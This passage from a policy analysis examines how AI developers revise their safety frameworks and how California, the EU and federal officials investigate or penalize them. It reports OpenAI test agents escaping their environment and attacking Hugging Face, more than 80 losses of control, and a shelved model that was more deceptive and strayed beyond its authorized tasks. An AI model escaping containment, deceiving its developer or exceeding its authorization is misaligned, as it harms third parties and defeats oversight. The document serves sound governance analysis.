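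That argument is serious, and it fits the fictional developer Tarn well. With a score of 26, Tarn would have had to wait, so its staff had a motive to shorten the test until the score was 17. Anthropic's remedy was to make the consequence less severe. Another would be to keep the consequence and have someone else run the test, as most proposed licensing schemes would require.

### When a looser promise is a correction

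Some of the 230 weakenings were probably improvements. In 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between some of its safety tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that one round had finished three days late because staff were getting better at drawing out what the model could do, and that a tight deadline would rush the tests. A longer interval may well make the results more reliable.

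The timing of version 2.2 looks more questionable. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic started applying the safeguards for those models the same month. It called the revision minor and published a redline. Anthropic may have been right that no company could reliably stop such insiders, but it made that judgment itself, just as the standard was about to apply.

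A looser promise is easier to accept as a correction if outsiders can examine the evidence for it, and if the company would plausibly have made the change with no launch approaching. It also helps if the company replaces what it removed with something of similar value. By these standards, Anthropic's case for version 3.0 is mixed. It gave detailed reasons, made the change before reaching the highest thresholds and added the risk reports. But the reports only disclose a danger that the pause would have limited.

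The argument from competition is the hardest to judge. If Tarn waits until spring and a rival launches an equally dangerous model next month, Tarn's restraint may protect nobody. Other developers share Anthropic's reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider whether similar models with weaker protections are already available.

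Each of these clauses is defensible by itself, but together they could let every company lower its standards by citing the others. Corley's operator had to apply to the NRC even though Ashby was already running at 70 rem. If some safeguards work only when every developer adopts them, as they do according to Google DeepMind's framework, that is a reason for someone outside the companies to set them.

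### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the same announcement, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

The compliance framework has some of what change control needs. Anthropic commits in it to publish a list of changes with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which goes a step beyond SB 53. The list covers four versions:

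| Version | Date | Main changes, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 19, 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | March 2, 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four categories |
| 1.2 | June 8, 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | July 24, 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

It is hard to tell from the entries whether a threshold went up or down. For example, Anthropic says it revised the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe a change in either direction. A reader would have to compare the old and new texts, but when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosted them. Mozilla requires certificate authorities to keep old versions of their statements available, and a similar rule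 for AI developers would prevent this.

The split also makes it harder to follow a promise between documents. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contained plans for security audits, including independent checks and tests by expert attackers, but version 3.0 has no equivalent. The compliance framework contains a shorter, vaguer statement that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu treats a move like this as a weakening, and found nothing in Anthropic's account of version 3.0 that connected the two texts.

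The move may, however, have made what remains of the promise easier to enforce, because California can penalize a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. The pause promise was in the voluntary policy, and the state would probably have struggled to enforce it after December 2025 even if Anthropic had retained it.

OpenAI made a similar split five months later. OpenAI (2026) said its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with the law, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Google DeepMind still appears to have one document. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, tentatively welcomed the single document and considered the separate compliance frameworks unnecessary.

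### One threshold under three sets of rules

In September 2025, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework and rewrote a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches this threshold needs a written safety argument before Google releases it or uses it widely in-house. Google also recommends stronger security for the model's weights.

Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the model must already have been used that way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google had made three edits:

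- It deleted "can or", so a model that is able to speed up research no longer counts until it has done so.
- It deleted "e.g. 2x", the only figure in the definition.
- It replaced a fixed comparison period with one that nobody has defined.

The last edit could raise or lower the threshold. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 units in 2025 and 2 units in 2026. The 2026 rate is twice the rate of the original period but only 1.33 times the 2025 rate, and it might be five times the rate of slower decades. Whoever chooses the comparison period therefore largely decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

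Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the revision in a Google blog post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. They also noted that Google would now review the safety of large internal deployments, which does strengthen the framework. They did not mention the missing figure. Zhu counts the change as a weakening that Google partly announced.

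Google could defend the new wording. The framework says Google may judge this threshold by its own rate of progress, and a company can observe what a model has done more reliably than what it could do. "E.g." also introduces an example, and Zhu's rules generally treat edits to examples as immaterial. Deleting "can or" is probably the more important change, because it can delay the safeguards until after the acceleration has begun.

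The lost figure still matters to anyone checking the company's work. METR could check how close Anthropic was to its own threshold because that threshold includes a factor of two, but a reviewer at Google would have no such number to check against.

The table shows what three sets of rules would have required if each had fully applied on September 22, 2025, the day Google published version 3.0. Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's enforcement powers were in force yet.

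| Rules | What Google would have had to do | When | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style change control | Compare each edit with version 2.0, record the answers and apply for permission to weaken the threshold | Before the change, with version 2.0 in force until the regulator decided | The regulator |
| SB 53 | Decide whether the modification was material and, if so, publish the new framework with a justification | Within 30 days, by October 22 | Nobody |
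| EU Code | Describe how and why the framework changed in a changelog, and give the AI Office the unredacted text | Within five business days, by September 29 if Google confirmed the framework on the day it published it | Nobody in advance, though the AI Office could challenge the result |

The nearest nuclear model is the rule for an operator's emergency and security programs, which requires approval only for changes that weaken them. Under that rule, Google would plainly need approval to delete "can or". It might argue that the other two edits were neutral, but it would have to put that argument in writing, and an inspector could read it. The regulator might well approve all three edits, perhaps on condition that Google chose a new figure.

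Under SB 53, the blog post might have been enough, because it gave a reason for the new definitions. The EU Code would also require Google to describe *how* the framework changed. Zhu thinks a general statement about sharper definitions would satisfy that duty, but the AI Office would have both texts and could take a stricter view. The public copy of version 3.0 gives the dates of earlier versions but no list of changes, although Google may have sent the AI Office a fuller account.

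Google published its next revision, version 3.1, in April 2026. It added earlier warning thresholds and tighter security, and the GovAI researcher called it a meaningful improvement. Google materially changed 16 existing commitments and strengthened ten of them. The *Frontier Safety Framework* now also includes a list of six changes. Its strict rate of 48 percent is the lowest in Zhu's study.

Google fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. The list also leaves out a change to the rule on revisions. Google had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises only to review it. The research threshold still refers to "historical rates".

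### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the list would have had 86 entries, covering 56 commitments weakened, removed or moved, four strengthened and 26 added. Anthropic could have compiled it with little effort, and a journalist could have read it in an afternoon.

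Zhu's suggestion that a redline would automatically satisfy the duty seems too generous. A redline shows which words have changed but does not identify which changes matter, and Zhu found that Anthropic's version 3.1 redline gave no direction for two of the five material changes. After a complete rewrite like version 3.0, almost every line would be marked. Developers should publish both and keep the old versions online.

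The proposal would strengthen the baseline more than the other four parts of change control. A company could still replace the standard, but not without drawing attention to the change, because readers would always know what the previous promise was and what had happened to it.

The list would also supply part of a screening test, because staff would have to classify each edit to the framework. Zhu's six kinds of material change could give New York's new office a ready-made definition of "material modification". But the company would classify its own edits, and it would not have to stop or ask anyone for approval if it classified one as "weaker".

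A company's list of changes would make inspection easier but no more common. An auditor could start with the entries marked "weaker" instead of accepting the current text as given, and the AI Office could check the list against the versions it already holds. Neither would learn from the list whether the company was keeping its remaining promises.

Penalties would be easier to apply, at least when a company leaves out an entry. The Attorney General could prove the omission by comparing two documents, whereas a misleading justification is harder to prove. Like SB 53's penalties, though, the duty would give companies a reason to write vaguer promises.

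Zhu's rule would leave prior approval as it is. Anthropic publicly removed its pause promise and explained the change at length, and it marked every edited word when it narrowed its security standard. Under Zhu's rule, Tarn could publish "biological threshold raised from 20 to 30 points: weaker" on Monday and still release its model on Thursday.

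## Who has been able to investigate, stop or penalize an AI developer

A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can revise it or break it. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, made it illegal for large developers to break such promises. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of doing so.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework requires extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

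OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It interpreted its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

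Midas doubted that OpenAI could know this. OpenAI has said it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, and one of its earlier, weaker models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The autonomy condition matters for change control regardless of who is right about the model. OpenAI was only clarifying its framework if the condition had always been there, but otherwise it had narrowed the trigger for a safeguard just when the narrower version was useful. Similarly, Tarn, the fictional developer with a threshold of 20 points, might have explained at its launch that the threshold applied only to models that could also order laboratory supplies. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material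 modification but not a clarification, and OpenAI decided which of the two this was.

The ambiguity may also protect OpenAI. A company can more easily rely on SB 53's good-faith exemption if the text supports two readings.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public outcome by early December. This doesn't show that OpenAI complied or that the state ignored the complaint, since officials may have investigated and found OpenAI's reading reasonable. But without a published decision, other developers still don't know how clearly they have to write their safety policies.

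In September, Midas also accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to settle than the first, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document. But only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so Midas could do little more than publicize both complaints.

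### The attack on Hugging Face

California acted publicly after the July break-in at Hugging Face, and later sued OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, puts the number of attacking agents at about 700.

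Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The damage was modest for an attack of this size, but it is more worrying that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Supporters of licensing argue that without inspection, outsiders can't know whether a company follows its written policy, but in this case OpenAI didn't know either. An inspector who read its records that week might have found nothing wrong, although one who had asked beforehand how the monitoring worked might have noticed the gap. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI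 systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

More cases came to light over the summer, and by September 30 OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about unintended activity by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some notices concerned models that had bypassed an organization's security controls, and others concerned models that might have disrupted an online service.

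### What the investigators could get

Several governments opened inquiries without needing OpenAI's permission. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on August 24. AEI's survey of state frontier AI laws covers only California, New York and Illinois, so Alabama was presumably relying on its general powers. At the end of September, news reports suggested that the Federal Trade Commission was about to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

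California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the investigation covers the Hugging Face incident, and the office is also monitoring whether the wider AI industry is complying with state law.

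California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says the company answered his request with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

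According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The 100 notices are consistent with both figures, because one incident can affect several organizations, and OpenAI may have sent notices about activity it doesn't count as a loss of control.

These are one side's allegations, and the suit came less than seven weeks after the September subpoena. Companies often negotiate for longer than that about what they must hand over. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,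 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Even so, if the figures are right, the inquiry roughly tripled the number of incidents the public knew about. That is useful inspection, and OpenAI could not end it by withdrawing an invitation, as Anthropic could end METR's. The inquiry was also slow. The state had no inspectors who could visit OpenAI in July, and was still arguing about documents in mid-November.

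Employees can speed up an inquiry like this, at some risk to themselves. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research while the two groups reviewed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, which may be true. SB 53's whistleblower rules would not clearly protect someone who went to METR instead of the authorities.

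### Why California used older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

The title page doesn't mention SB 53, and neither do the reports by the Associated Press, Xinhua and CyberScoop. The state could still use SB 53 to support its case, because a plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice by showing that the defendant broke another statute. But the state did not make SB 53 the main claim in its biggest case against an AI developer, and there are good reasons why it might not have.

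The hack probably fell outside the reporting rules of SB 53, California's first AI safety law, which cover a loss of control only if it hurts or kills someone. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now says the governor should have accepted his stricter bill, SB 1047.

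SB 53's duty to follow a framework applies even if nobody gets hurt. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. That sounds like a breach the law penalizes, but OpenAI had by then split its policy in two. It could argue that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary and that California can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, in which case SB 53 may not cover the monitoring promise.

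California's Unfair Competition Law can apply to OpenAI's public promises about safety. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, says OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models carefully and test them in secure environments. For that allegation, it shouldn't matter much whether OpenAI made the promise in a legal filing, a voluntary policy or a blog post.

The two older laws would treat a revised framework differently. If Tarn openly raised its threshold from 20 to 30 before releasing its model, it would be hard to accuse Tarn of misleading anyone about the new number. A nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so the edit would be no defense, and the state would still have a standard that Tarn could not rewrite.

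The nuisance standard is very vague. Tarn couldn't look up how much danger counts as a nuisance, and a judge would decide that only after a lawsuit, probably prompted by some harm. By contrast, an engineer at Ashby, the fictional nuclear plant, can work out in an afternoon whether new filters need permission. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's theory.

Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's suit, four nonprofits ask for a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". A private plaintiff has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

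If Bonta wins, or OpenAI settles, the remedy could be more like change control than anything in SB 53 is. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. If an order required a particular kind of monitoring, OpenAI could not stop that monitoring without going back to the court, and breaking the order would be contempt. The judge would be doing part of a regulator's job, but only for one company and a short list of commitments.

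California Attorney General Bonta has obtained commitments from OpenAI before. His office reviews what happens to charitable assets in the state, so it reviewed the 2025 plan to restructure OpenAI, which began as a charity. After investigating for about a year and a half, he announced concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The review let him negotiate before the restructuring happened, but most developers will never need such a review.

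### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor new models during training and testing and to watch for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It would also set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

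This would address the actual failure better than a longer list of reportable incidents. It would also prevent a developer from weakening its framework by deleting a promise to monitor. Adequate monitoring would still need to be defined, and OpenAI has just shown, with GPT-5.3-Codex, how much can depend on how a single condition is interpreted.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra costs could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he accepted that the protections might be necessary even if OpenAI benefits from them. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that young companies often can't absorb such costs. That concern is weaker while the rules apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

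### How the penalties compare with revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Let *P* be the penalty and *R* the developer's annual revenue. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the time the developer needs to earn the money is

hours = 8,760 × *P* / *R*.

A company just past the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would need 17.5 hours to bring in $1 million. At $10 billion a year, the figure used for Tarn in the European example, it would take about 53 minutes.

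The state's suit asks for less per violation but could lead to a much larger total. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, or $5,000 per violation if both are liable. The total depends on how the court counts violations, and California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement. The table assumes that the court awards the full amount for every violation and that both defendants are liable. The figures of one million users and $10 billion in combined revenue for the defendants are also assumptions.

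| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 | 0.004% |
| Each action the agents took against Hugging Face, as alleged | 17,600 | $88 million | 0.88% |
| Each user who saw a misleading promise | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 50% |

If 80 incidents each counted as one violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, or 0.8 percent of the company's revenue. The European Union could fine the same company up to $300 million. The older consumer law could produce either the smallest or the largest of the three penalties, and nobody can say which in advance. A company deciding whether to skip a safeguard may not give much weight to such an uncertain penalty.

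Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he calls illegal. Taking back the profit removes the incentive only if a company is certain to lose the case. If Tarn gained $400 million from an early launch and had a one-in-five chance of having to give it all back, its expected gain would still be $320 million. The state therefore also needs a penalty, or an order that stops the activity.

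### Federal control over releases

The federal government has used an export law to force a developer to take models off the market. Neither California nor the European Commission is known to have forced a developer to withdraw a model.

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

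*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The description fits in one important way, because companies now have reason to think the government can keep a model off the market. That makes a request from officials hard to refuse even when the framework is formally voluntary. Advocates of licensing wanted someone outside the company to have that power, and Congress did not have to pass a licensing law to create it.

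The government is not publicly known to have used this power in response to a change to a safety framework. Every reported case concerns the release of a model. Anthropic revised two sets of thresholds in its compliance framework on June 8, four days before the Commerce Department acted, and revised one of them again on July 24, about three weeks after the models became available again. No official is known to have objected to or asked about either revision.

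Whether that matters depends on what officials compare a model with. Tarn can get a model through by raising the threshold in its own policy if officials check only against that policy, but it gains nothing by weakening its framework if they have their own limits. Outsiders can't tell which test officials use. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not give out details.

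Without published criteria, outsiders have no baseline or screening test for the arrangement. A developer can't predict which changes would cause trouble, and a competitor can't tell whether it is getting the same treatment. Officials could also tighten or relax their standard without anyone noticing, much as the Department of Energy rewrote its nuclear safety orders in private. There may be good reasons to keep the details of some tests secret, since they could help an attacker, but that is a weaker reason to hide who decides, what kinds of risk they consider, or how a company can challenge the result.

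Control over releases would not have prevented the July attack either. The agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so there was no release to block. A company could avoid this kind of control by using its best models internally for longer.

The administration has asked companies for broader promises. OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House in the fall to more internal oversight and independent audits, but the agreement is nonbinding, so the administration cannot enforce it. Duball cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated an early version before the companies met President Trump. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that the developers would have to make the commitments more specific.

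### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers sometimes halt their own releases. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

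In August, OpenAI also paused some internal work on an upcoming Astra model because the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and the company wanted stronger security first. On September 25, it announced a pause in training its most capable models, which ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the state's complaint. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

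OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of a standard it had written and could presumably have lowered, even though it had strong competitors. This is evidence that a baseline can constrain a company that is able to edit it. The Tarn example, in which executives raised their threshold on Monday and released on Thursday, is a simplification. Real companies employ people who take these standards seriously, and some of them can delay a product.

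It is harder to say how much of this restraint was voluntary. By late September, OpenAI faced a subpoena from Alabama and an investigation by California, and Bonta served his own subpoena two days after the Reuters report. Releasing a model with known behavioral problems that week would have been a legal risk as well as a safety risk. The shelving may show that internal standards work, or only that they work while several governments are watching, and we can't tell which from one case.

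OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was also fairly short. The newer model may have behaved better. To confirm that, an outsider would need to see the tests and pass marks OpenAI used in September and check that GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same ones.
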